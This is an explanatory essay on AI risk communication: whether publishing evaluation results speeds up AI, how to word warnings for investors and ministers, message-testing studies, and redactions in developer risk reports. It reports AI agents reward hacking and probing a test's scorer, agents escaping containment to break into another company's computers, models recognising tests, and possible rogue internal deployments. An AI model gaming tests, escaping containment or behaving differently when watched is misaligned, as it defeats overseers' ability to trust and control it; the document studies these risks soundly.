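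Christiano believed that most researchers who think about AI safety agreed with him about sharing, and a survey later that year supports him. A grant-maker at Open Philanthropy asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether it should fund better measurements of what language models can do. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Eleven said their first instinct was to feel torn. The grant-maker chose whom to ask, influenced funding in the field and didn't make the survey anonymous, so some critics may have kept quiet. One respondent feared that tests would give a false sense of security, and doubted anyone had a workable plan for responding to dangerous results.

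### Readable steps and reward hacking

Another reason Christiano didn't worry about speeding up agents was that he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. An agent that works through steps people can read is easier to supervise than one huge model that gives an answer without explanation, and it can reach the same ability using a weaker model. He wrote that agents seemed able to reach human-level usefulness before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting how people measure success instead of doing what they wanted.

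Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the replies. He expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and to apply it to whole tasks in complicated environments. The model would then find its own methods, which people might not be able to follow. Christiano replied with a prediction that the gap between a model's instant answers and its reasoned ones would keep growing, and that models would go on using steps that people could at least superficially understand. He thought training on whole tasks would make only a marginal difference to performance.

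Each was partly right. Models do far better when they reason at length, and they still write much of their reasoning in ordinary language. But since late 2024 developers have made large gains by rewarding models for correct answers, which is closer to what Habryka expected. Rewarding only correct answers could also lead models to reason in ways people can't follow, as METR's founder, Beth Barnes, agreed in the podcast interview *The most important graph in AI right now*. She thought some examples OpenAI had published already showed signs of this.

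Christiano seems to have been wrong about reward hacking. METR reported it in leading models in mid-2025, when those models could complete software tasks that take people an hour or two. METR also investigated the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test of hacking skills, and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Agents were useful by then, but they had started gaming their tests well before they could replace most skilled workers.

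This weakens the case for speeding up agents, but not for publishing what they can do. Christiano told his critics that either argument alone was enough to justify sharing. One critic who replied rejected his view of agents but still thought sharing was good overall.

Later evidence supports his worry about developers who underestimate their models. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported in METR's *Notes* that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their intentions from tests of their abilities. They used AI agents to examine 19 tests of intentions and 36 of abilities. A model often showed that it had recognized a test by noting that its surroundings looked fake or that a task was a trap. A reassuring result is weaker evidence if the model recognized the test, and outsiders can't account for that unless somebody tells them.

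### From redactions to a public tracker

ARC Evals didn't take Christiano's advice at first. It removed the full transcripts, and the more detailed accounts of what the agents did well or badly, from its August 2023 report on agents. In *Managing risks of our own work* (2023), it said its best guess was that publishing more would reduce risk, and that most of the people concerned would approve. But some reviewers of the draft had serious concerns, so the team decided to be cautious. It shared some of the removed material privately with developers and policymakers, and invited safety researchers to ask for more.

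Toran Bruce Richards had already told the team that a description of its tests on GPT-4 gave him the idea for Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal by itself. The team thought a similar program would have appeared soon anyway, because LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, had developed independently. Habryka also complained that Auto-GPT didn't work. This is the most concrete case of acceleration in the debate, and its effect seems to have been small.

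One reply to Christiano argued that the main question for any such test is whether somebody would have tried the same thing anyway. If a dangerous agent is about to appear regardless, it is better to try a similar one under supervision first. Another reply warned that secrecy could hurt safety researchers. Developers discuss new techniques freely, so a safety community that withholds them from its own members may be the last to see a change coming.

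ARC Evals accepted that its work could make harmful abilities easier to develop. It appointed an outside committee, described in METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, to advise it on its most dangerous activities. The committee couldn't overrule the team but could criticise it in public.

METR has since become much more open. It now publicly tracks the length of task each leading model can complete, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. According to its *Updates*, METR published its views in June 2025 on what companies should share about their models' risks, and by 2026 it was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports and looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

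For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR examine their most capable internal models, which the public couldn't use. METR saw the models' raw reasoning and received private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. It wrote private reports before publishing a general one. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Officials could hardly have learned this from using a chatbot, and the finding doesn't include instructions for building a more capable model.

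### Does a public score start a contest?

In 2023 a commenter worried that developers would compete for the best result on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. ARC Evals answered that it was already publishing only how many agents had completed each task, which made comparisons harder. METR's tracker removes that protection because it names the models, so anyone can compare them, investors as easily as officials.

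*How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could easily raise its score on METR's benchmark, even by accident. In 2025 the best models could complete tasks of one to four hours. METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and their subjects were public. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also argues that the benchmark isn't designed well enough to justify its influence. If these criticisms are right, the benchmark is less useful as a warning than its fame suggests, and developers can produce impressive results without equally impressive progress.

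A METR researcher, speaking for himself, suggested what people would see if METR's tracker were mainly driving investment. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, business customers would choose models by their scores, and leaked plans would contain targets such as 16-hour tasks by the second quarter. He thought the world looked quite different from that. Someone at a frontier developer also said the tracker had nothing to do with the company's interest in longer tasks. Both have a stake in the answer, but the test is a good one, and a journalist could check much of it.

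METR's openness can also reduce enthusiasm for AI. In a 2025 trial, it found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. Its staff considered stressing only the more robust finding, that the programmers had overestimated how much the tools helped them, but they reported the slowdown prominently too because they had measured it and were confident in the measurement (METR, 2025). An investor who reads everything METR publishes may therefore be less excited than one who sees only the tracker.

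METR also regretted not making it clearer that its results on task length covered only software tasks that a computer can score automatically. Many readers thought the results applied to all work. Clearer explanations could prevent any funding based on this mistake.

### Opening up the laboratories

By 2025 the argument had moved from tests of released models to what companies know about their unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, had once thought that openness about AGI would start a race that somebody careless would win. He explained why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

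Kokotajlo estimated that the public usually hears about a new AI ability 3 to 9 months after it first exists in a laboratory. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this delay, partly for fear that competitors would race harder, leaving a few dozen people to decide whether the most powerful AI in the world was safe. He wanted companies to publish their internal test scores once their models passed a certain level, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, and explain publicly why they believed their systems were safe.

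He no longer thought secrecy would slow rivals down much, because they would race about as hard as they could anyway and China's government would find out through spying. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

A reader objected that American companies don't spy on each other as well as Soviet agents did, so publishing internal results could show a rival which line of research works and help it raise a very large investment. The rival might also train its model on the outputs of the better one. Another reader answered that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, but the public doesn't, and can dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them. The first reader still worried that information might flow from careful companies to reckless ones, but accepted that more openness would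 probably increase spending on safety.

The fundraising part of this objection looks weaker after 2026, since investors valued Anthropic at about the same multiple of its revenue before and after it revealed Mythos. But that is one company, and the case doesn't show whether the disclosure helped its rivals raise money. The concern about research directions is harder to dismiss, because a rival that learns what works can save months without raising more money. METR accepted a version of this concern in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), writing that developers should be more open about unreleased models but needn't share everything.

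### Has the hazard shrunk?

For private money, it almost certainly has. Four companies are spending $725bn a year, or about $2bn a day. If a speech persuaded an investor to put $1bn into AI, it would add the equivalent of 12 hours of that spending. The $2.25m that Thiel's firm put into DeepMind in 2010 would cover less than two minutes. Much of the extra money would also bid up the price of chips and electricity that other developers wanted, which would slow them a little in the short run, although higher prices would eventually encourage suppliers to build more.

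There are exceptions to this average. A founder with a neglected idea may still depend on a single investor, as Hassabis apparently did. Current spending also depends on investors who could lose confidence, as some did in October 2026. After a crash, a persuasive account of AI's power might matter again.

Governments could add more than investors. The $32bn a year that American senators proposed in 2024 would have equalled only about 4% of the four companies' planned spending, but a crash programme could be much larger. Spending 1% of the United States' national output would add roughly $300bn a year, or about 40% of the companies' planned spending. The government could also do things that money alone can't, such as approving power stations quickly, giving AI equipment priority over other orders, or making companies pool their computers. A government in a country with no frontier developer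 might add even more in proportion, since private investors there have done less.

Talking to investors about AI's power is therefore probably less dangerous than it was in 2010, but the same isn't clearly true of talking to a head of government who hasn't yet decided to build AGI.

The argument that nothing can make companies race harder also depends on them already going as fast as they can. That was more plausible in April 2025, when Kokotajlo made the argument, than after September 2026, when OpenAI paused training of its best models. A company that is holding back can speed up, and news of a rival's success could end its pause even if the news attracted no new investment. A report from an outside evaluator that the rival had also paused would give the company a reason to wait.

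## Which messages convey the danger without making the technology more attractive?

The best way to warn people about AI without making it more attractive is probably to explain that whoever builds it may lose control of it, and then ask them to do something other than build it. Karnofsky recommended roughly this in 2023. Researchers have since tested many warnings on the public and found that they raise concern and sometimes increase support for regulation. Few of these studies checked whether a warning also makes people want AI sooner, and no published experiment seems to have tested warnings on investors or officials.

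### A danger to whoever builds it

In the post about the friend who runs off to build AI, Karnofsky was wary of telling people only that powerful AI is important and may arrive soon, since many respond by wanting to build it before others do. He was also wary of warnings that call AI dangerous without explaining how, or that mention only the risks that are easiest to understand. A listener who doesn't know why AI is dangerous can't tell when the danger has passed. Someone who thinks the whole problem is chatbots that explain how to make poisons may favour building AI as fast as possible once a company fixes that.

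Karnofsky wanted people to hear instead that AI could turn against all humans, including its builders. He also wanted them to know that a system may look safe when it isn't, and that developers should have to show a system is safe before they deploy it.

The danger to the builders themselves matters because the motive to build first depends on who would be harmed. In the earlier game between two states, getting AGI first was worth 10, losing the race –10 and a catastrophe –50. The table shows how much a state gains by building rather than holding back, depending on what its officials believe.

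| What officials believe about AGI | Gain from building if the rival holds back | Gain from building if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of catastrophe | 10 | 10 |
| 20% risk of catastrophe, but only if the rival gets it first | 10 | 14 |
| 20% risk of catastrophe for both states, whoever builds it | –2 | 8 |

An official who hears only that AI is dangerous may assume the danger is that it will fall into the wrong hands, which gives him a stronger reason to race than if nobody had warned him. If he understands that his own country's system could escape control, building it becomes a bad idea if the rival doesn't build one. He would still build if he were sure the rival was going to, so a speaker also has to persuade him that the rival might hold back.

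The point about misleading appearances keeps the official from concluding that his own side has solved the problem. Karnofsky imagined a series of worrying incidents, after which companies train their systems to behave better. The incidents become rarer and everyone relaxes, but the systems have just learned to limit their misbehaviour to times when nobody can catch them. He wrote in 2023 that AI didn't really do this yet. In 2026, METR published evidence that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes his worry more concrete.

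Karnofsky borrows a comparison from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that explains the danger without any claim about how fast AI is improving. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest, some will flatter him and some plan to rob him, but they all behave well at the interview. The comparison should suit investors because the victim is the company's owner.

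These messages take longer to explain than "AI is dangerous", and Karnofsky admits that people balk at them because they sound like science fiction. He therefore prefers repeated conversations to viral posts, and wants listeners to understand the argument well enough to defend it in a detailed discussion. He bases this advice on experience and offers no test of it.

### Two briefings, rewritten

The following briefings are invented. The first is a warning that a well-meaning speaker might give to a wealthy investor.

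> AI may match people at most intellectual work within a few years. The length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every few months, and the first company to reach human level could dominate every industry. But the technology is also extremely dangerous, so it is vital that responsible people build it.

Here is a version that follows Karnofsky's advice.

> AI may match people at most intellectual work within a few years, and the companies building it don't know how to make such a system reliably do what they want. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated for a test broke into another company's computers. A more capable system could do far more damage, and its owners would have no special protection. Good intentions won't prevent this. Test results may be falsely reassuring, because some models can recognize a test. You could pay for research on controlling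 AI or for outsiders to test it. If you own shares in a developer, you could ask who outside the company has examined its newest model, and what finding would make the company stop.

The revised message keeps the opening claim that the technology is powerful, because the investor has no reason to worry about a weak technology. It leaves out the growth rate and the prize, because he can understand the danger without them. It also replaces "extremely dangerous" with a particular failure that could hurt the owners.

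The most important change is to the ending. Telling a rich man that responsible people must build AI comes close to asking him to invest in a company that seems responsible, as Anthropic's first backers did. The new version gives him reasons to doubt that he can pick a responsible company, and suggests other ways to spend his money. It may still fail because, as the earlier calculation showed, an investor who cares only about profit can understand the whole danger and invest anyway, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

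A minister might hear this:

> AGI could arrive before the next election. It would transform the economy and give the country that had it an overwhelming military advantage. China is investing heavily. AGI could also be catastrophic, and we need to be prepared.

The speaker could say this instead:

> Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, and they could succeed before the next election. Nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control. A country that built one first might not be able to use it, and could be the first country it harms. I am asking you to require developers to show outside examiners that a system is safe before deploying it, and to seek the same rule in other countries, including China. Some experts think the danger is small, and I can explain why they disagree with me.

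The revised message leaves out the military advantage, because that claim assumes the winner could control what it had built. It also leaves out the word "unprepared", because a minister could prepare by building AGI. China is still in the message, but as a country to negotiate with. The request for a common rule addresses the case in the last column of the table, where a state gains by building if it expects its rival to build.

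The sentence about experts makes the briefing less forceful but more accurate. The minister's advisers will quickly find people who disagree with the speaker, so the sentence also protects her credibility.

### Effects on concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest tests of whether warnings about extinction change what people worry about. In three preregistered online experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, the harm it does now or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about present ones, which still worried them much more.

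So mentioning extinction probably doesn't make listeners forget about biased or intrusive software. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, points out that the result doesn't show how such warnings affect funding and institutional priorities. Those effects matter most for acceleration.

A talk can also change people's estimates of the risk. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5%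 to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 percentage points, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of the audience of 180 are missing from the comparison. There was no control group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own speech. The pattern still makes sense, because newcomers have the most to learn. But newcomers are also the most likely to discover from such a talk that AI could be very powerful, and the survey did not ask whether anyone now wanted to invest in it.

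### Effects on support for rules

In a pilot study, Noah Wilson asked people to read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence based on Cotra's story of the child and the company. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Participants may have given the answers they thought the researcher wanted, but it is encouraging that a story in which the owner is the victim seemed to make regulation more appealing.

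In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful appeal about catastrophic AI risk did the most to raise people's sense of danger. A hopeful appeal did the most to increase their support for regulation, partly by persuading them it could work. This supports ending a briefing with a request the listener might think achievable.

People may need less persuading to support AI rules than advocates assume. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that American voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, and that support for oversight held up when the wording changed. The institute campaigns on the subject, but it paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each. If its findings are right, a speaker who wants public support for testing AI doesn't have to dwell on how powerful AI might become.

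Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

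The method ranks messages but can't show how much each one changes a person's mind. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about extinction make people more worried, but such a warning could still rank last. The results also depend on what people are asked. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, respondents gave extinction and replacement by machines as two of the top reasons not to develop advanced AI. People may think extinction is a good reason to stop and still be more willing to sign a petition about their children.

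Extinction was also the least motivating harm in a British trial. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology entrepreneur, gives the scores as 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs and 14 for human extinction. The scores seem to be relative to the highest, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act on extinction. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

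The messages that work best on the public may be bad ones to give investors. An employer who hears that "AI will take people's jobs" may see a way to save the wages that his employees fear losing. To someone deciding whether to buy shares in an AI developer, a prediction of mass unemployment suggests high sales. Warnings about harm to children have no such appeal. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which they attribute to a concern with security. Karnofsky's argument suggests that an official with the same concern might respond by wanting the weapon.

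### Effects on the wish to go faster

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closest to testing whether a warning starts a race. They surveyed 2,000 Americans for a report published in 2019 by a centre within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, everybody first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

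- A national security official wanted heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned about the arms race, which the article said could make a catastrophic war more likely.
- Stephen Hawking urged people to use AI for the good of everyone, in an article that gave the same warning about war.

Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed people's views. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, though it is unclear from GovAI's text what the percentage measures. The official's call to stay ahead had little effect. Even people who saw no article had already read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how people react when they first hear about a race.

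The result may also be partly due to chance. Three articles and two questions make six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test would still be about one in four. Musk's and Hawking's articles both mentioned a catastrophic war, so it is unclear why only Musk's worked.

Zhang and Dafoe's explanation is still useful. People in the survey often saw no conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China, and those who read Musk's warning were more likely to see one. If seeing that conflict is why they turned against investment, a speaker should explain what harm a race would do instead of just calling it dangerous. She could tell the minister that a crash programme would make an agreement with China harder to reach.

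In the experiment on fearful and hopeful appeals, the fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, which is close to the opposite of racing. Neither experiment suggests that warnings make the public want AI development to go faster. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, but it didn't test the effect of a warning.

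Members of the public can't start an AI company or a military programme, so their answers may be a poor guide to how people with money or authority respond. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, but a survey of views doesn't show which messages would change them. A researcher could give the two versions of the minister's briefing to randomly chosen legislative staff and ask how they would divide a fixed budget between building AI, testing it and negotiating with other countries. The same test would work for investors, and it would be a more direct measure of the harm Karnofsky described than any question about how concerned people are.

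### Should a speaker begin with extinction?

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that people who believe AI could kill everyone should tell officials so, because listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and take a threat more seriously if the speaker does. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest claim his companions made was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

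Soares also reports that he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book, and that five praised it strongly. This is relevant because Karnofsky worried most about people in national security. But people who agree to read a book are probably more sympathetic than their colleagues, and someone can praise a warning and still want their country to build the technology. No member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public at the time.

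Even a plain warning can leave a policymaker thinking about the race, as JD Vance's response to *AI 2027* shows. The American vice-president had read the scenario, which describes a race to superintelligence. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought this showed Vance was intent on racing, but Soares was encouraged that he was considering the real problem. In terms of the earlier table, Vance seemed to take the danger to the builder seriously but doubt that the rival would hold back, and repeating that AI could kill everyone wouldn't answer that doubt.

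Soares and a friend also drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to report on safety each year. Soares had urged the drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write it, thought a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for an ordinary attempt to regulate a new industry. He cites Senator Ted Cruz's complaint that regulation would put the United States behind China. Cruz's remark suggests that listeners will think about competition even if no one mentions extinction. But Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both his view and his friend's.

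A 2023 post, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, gives another reason to mention extinction. If officials worry only about misuse, they may make companies stop chatbots from helping with biological weapons. The companies will spend heavily on that problem and then keep building more powerful systems. An advocate who later says that these systems could kill everyone will have to persuade the officials again and explain why she hadn't mentioned it before. The post also warns that intelligence agencies will hear points about AI's capabilities "ten times louder than danger-related points". Its author had persuaded one campaign to change a web page about AI hacking everything, partly because it might have encouraged people to invest in AI for cyberattacks.

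One reader defended imperfect regulation by comparing its odds with those of a more drastic approach. Suppose imperfect regulation has a 50% chance of preventing disaster if AI improves gradually and no chance if it improves suddenly, while the drastic approach has a 5% chance in either case. If gradual progress is 80% likely, imperfect regulation has a 40% chance of working. The drastic approach is better only if gradual progress is less than 10% likely. This calculation assumes that regulating misuse first doesn't make stronger rules harder to pass later, but the author feared that it would.

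The author later partly changed his mind after talking to people who work in policy. He thought it might be fine to raise other risks to get a meeting and then discuss extinction as well, preferably with a draft bill and an experienced colleague. He has since revised his views again and says the post no longer fully represents them.

Others would start with familiar harms because more people will organise against them. The entrepreneur who described the British trial points out that about 300 people attended the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries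 that campaigners who take up everybody's complaints will lose sight of extinction, and that popular demands such as stopping data centres don't always make good policy.

The two approaches can work in sequence. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts on groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the best script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face break-in, then future catastrophes, and ended with specific rules. An earlier script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. When Engagious replaced those warnings with the break-in, catastrophe no longer sounded far-fetched,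 and many people were horrified.

Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or how large the effect was, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. But the break-in is a good example for Karnofsky's purpose, because one of the most skilled developers in the world failed to contain its own agents. Some conservative men still worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so worrying about China didn't necessarily make them want to race.

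For an investor or a minister, loss of control is probably a better starting point than jobs. They don't need to join a protest, and a discussion of jobs may only remind them of AI's commercial value. The choice of comparison also matters. The 2023 statement on extinction compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but governments have wanted nuclear weapons for as long as they have feared them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. That warning would give airlines no reason to hurry to fly the aircraft first.

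### Leaving something out without misleading

A speaker who avoids talking about AI's power has to be careful not to deceive anyone. Leahy and Gabe argue that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leaves people believing something false, whatever the motive. They were criticising people who privately thought AGI development should stop but publicly supported milder measures. A reader replied that this could be misleading but that most people wouldn't call it a lie, and that asking for a second-best policy needn't be dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't pretend that $15 is their ideal.

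The reader is right about the word "lie", but a listener may feel just as deceived. Another reader cited Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then turned to its effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs. When another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't said what his worst fear was, Altman replied that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". The reader called this a lie of omission. Altman's first answer is easy to defend because Blumenthal had brought up jobs, but the second is harder to defend if Altman still feared extinction, since he was by then answering a direct question about his worst fear.

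The rewritten briefings leave out the doubling of task lengths and the military advantage, which is acceptable if the listener can still form a correct view of what the speaker believes. If the minister asks whether AGI could give his country an advantage, the speaker should say yes if she thinks so, and explain why the country might not be able to control AGI. She must not tell him that AI is overhyped just to dampen his interest, or that the builder would certainly lose control if she thinks the chance is one in ten. She also shouldn't talk only about bioweapons if her main worry is superintelligence. Soares thinks people can tell when a proposed rule is much too weak for the danger it is meant to address, and become suspicious.

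Soares's demand for confidence also has a limit. One experienced speaker warned in a reply to him that if a speaker treats the danger as obvious, listeners who don't find it obvious may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots. He tells his own listeners which parts of his argument are easier to accept, such as that AI is important, and which are harder, such as that it might want to take what people have. This difference is the problem Karnofsky described, but his approach suggests a remedy. Speakers can warn listeners that they will probably accept the claim about AI's power first, and ask them not to act on it until they have heard the rest.

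### When a listener turns to violence

Vivid warnings can be hazardous even if they don't make anyone want to build AI. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He was reportedly carrying a list of AI executives' home addresses. According to Transformer, he had written online about the risk that AI would destroy humanity and posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

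The attack started a debate about whether talk of extinction encourages violence. Someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone may think almost anything is justified to stop them. Transformer replies that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect, and that political campaigns give angry people something better to do. One attack can't settle the question, particularly as the man may have had other motives. But speakers can describe the danger without suggesting violence. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

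## What should be held back, from whom, and who should decide?

People who learn something dangerous about an AI system should usually explain the danger but hold back the methods, and they can tell regulators and outside reviewers more than they tell the public. They should avoid deciding alone where possible, because if each person who knows a secret decides separately, the one most optimistic about sharing it decides for everyone. But a group that lets any member veto a disclosure will stay silent too often.

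### What a test for dangerous abilities gives away

Developers test their models for abilities such as breaking into computers or helping to make weapons. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list four things from these tests that could do harm if they spread:

- The results may show that a new kind of weapon is possible, which could lead a government to invest in it.
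- Someone could use the test questions to train a model to be better at the dangerous task.
- The techniques that testers use to bring out a model's hidden abilities may also work for a criminal with a similar model.
- Testers sometimes train a model to be dangerous so that they can study it, and the model is then a hazard in itself.

An official can understand the danger without seeing the questions, the techniques or the model. The results are harder to withhold because officials need them to understand the danger.

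Sharing results before a model is released can also lead a developer's rivals to hurry. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers tell each other promptly when a model behaves in unintended ways, but say little about how they trained it. For dangerous abilities, they suggest that a developer report only that its model has passed a fairly high threshold, and wait until release to say more.

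Suppose a test has 20 steps and a developer reports only whether its model completes at least 15. A rival whose model completes 14 learns that it is between one and six steps behind, which is less likely to make it rush than news that it is one step behind. But an official who relies on the same reports sees no change while the score rises from 2 to 14. The developer could solve this by giving the official every score in confidence and telling rivals only whether the model has reached the threshold.

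Threshold reports do less to prevent the reaction Karnofsky fears, because a minister doesn't need details to want a model that can help design weapons.

Their value also depends on who sets the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, but had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company had rewritten that threshold, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such people and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Someone who heard only that the models had not crossed the threshold would not have known that they might give significant help, or that the threshold had changed.

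### Redacted reports

A developer can give different readers different amounts of information. Anthropic (2025) removed passages from the public version of its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 that would have made misuse easier or revealed commercial secrets without enough public benefit. Its technical staff and METR could read the full text. Anthropic applied the same principle to a model in 2026, when it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos.

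If an outsider reads the full text, the public can check whether a company is hiding too much. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR counted five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with fairly little downside.

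The count suggests that commercial secrecy accounts for more of the missing text than public safety does. But a trade secret about training may help a rival build a more powerful model, so withholding it can slow AI development whatever the company's motive. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is being careful or just protecting its business.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 commits the company to disclosing every redaction and trying to give a brief reason for it. It requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are large enough that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. Below that threshold, Anthropic can remove important material without outside review of the decision.

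Anthropic removed its account of one incident entirely from its August 2026 report. It had given a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to look for omissions in the draft. The model's review listed this incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and objected that the company could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic printed the criticism. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but the objection is specific enough for an outsider with the full text to check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, could have requested an outside review but had not done so. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that he would at least request one next time.

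Even a reviewer who sees the full text can't find risks in it that the developer failed to notice. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the systems it used to collect human feedback, which about 50,000 people could use. When the company published its first Risk Report in February 2026, it had not considered those systems as a source of risk. It disclosed the gap in August, partly so that other developers would check for the same problem. By then the filters were running on those systems, so the disclosure could help other companies without helping attackers exploit the gap.

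### Secret research

Some safety researchers have kept their results secret in case developers use them to make AI more powerful. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, announced that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction up to then to worries about openness.

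MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) explains the worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation. It makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make the computer faster, so MIRI could safely publish a discovery like it. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI did not know which of these its discoveries would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

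MIRI's staff also reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, because they no longer had to decide whether an idea was dangerous before mentioning it to a colleague. But MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, and it called these drawbacks substantial.
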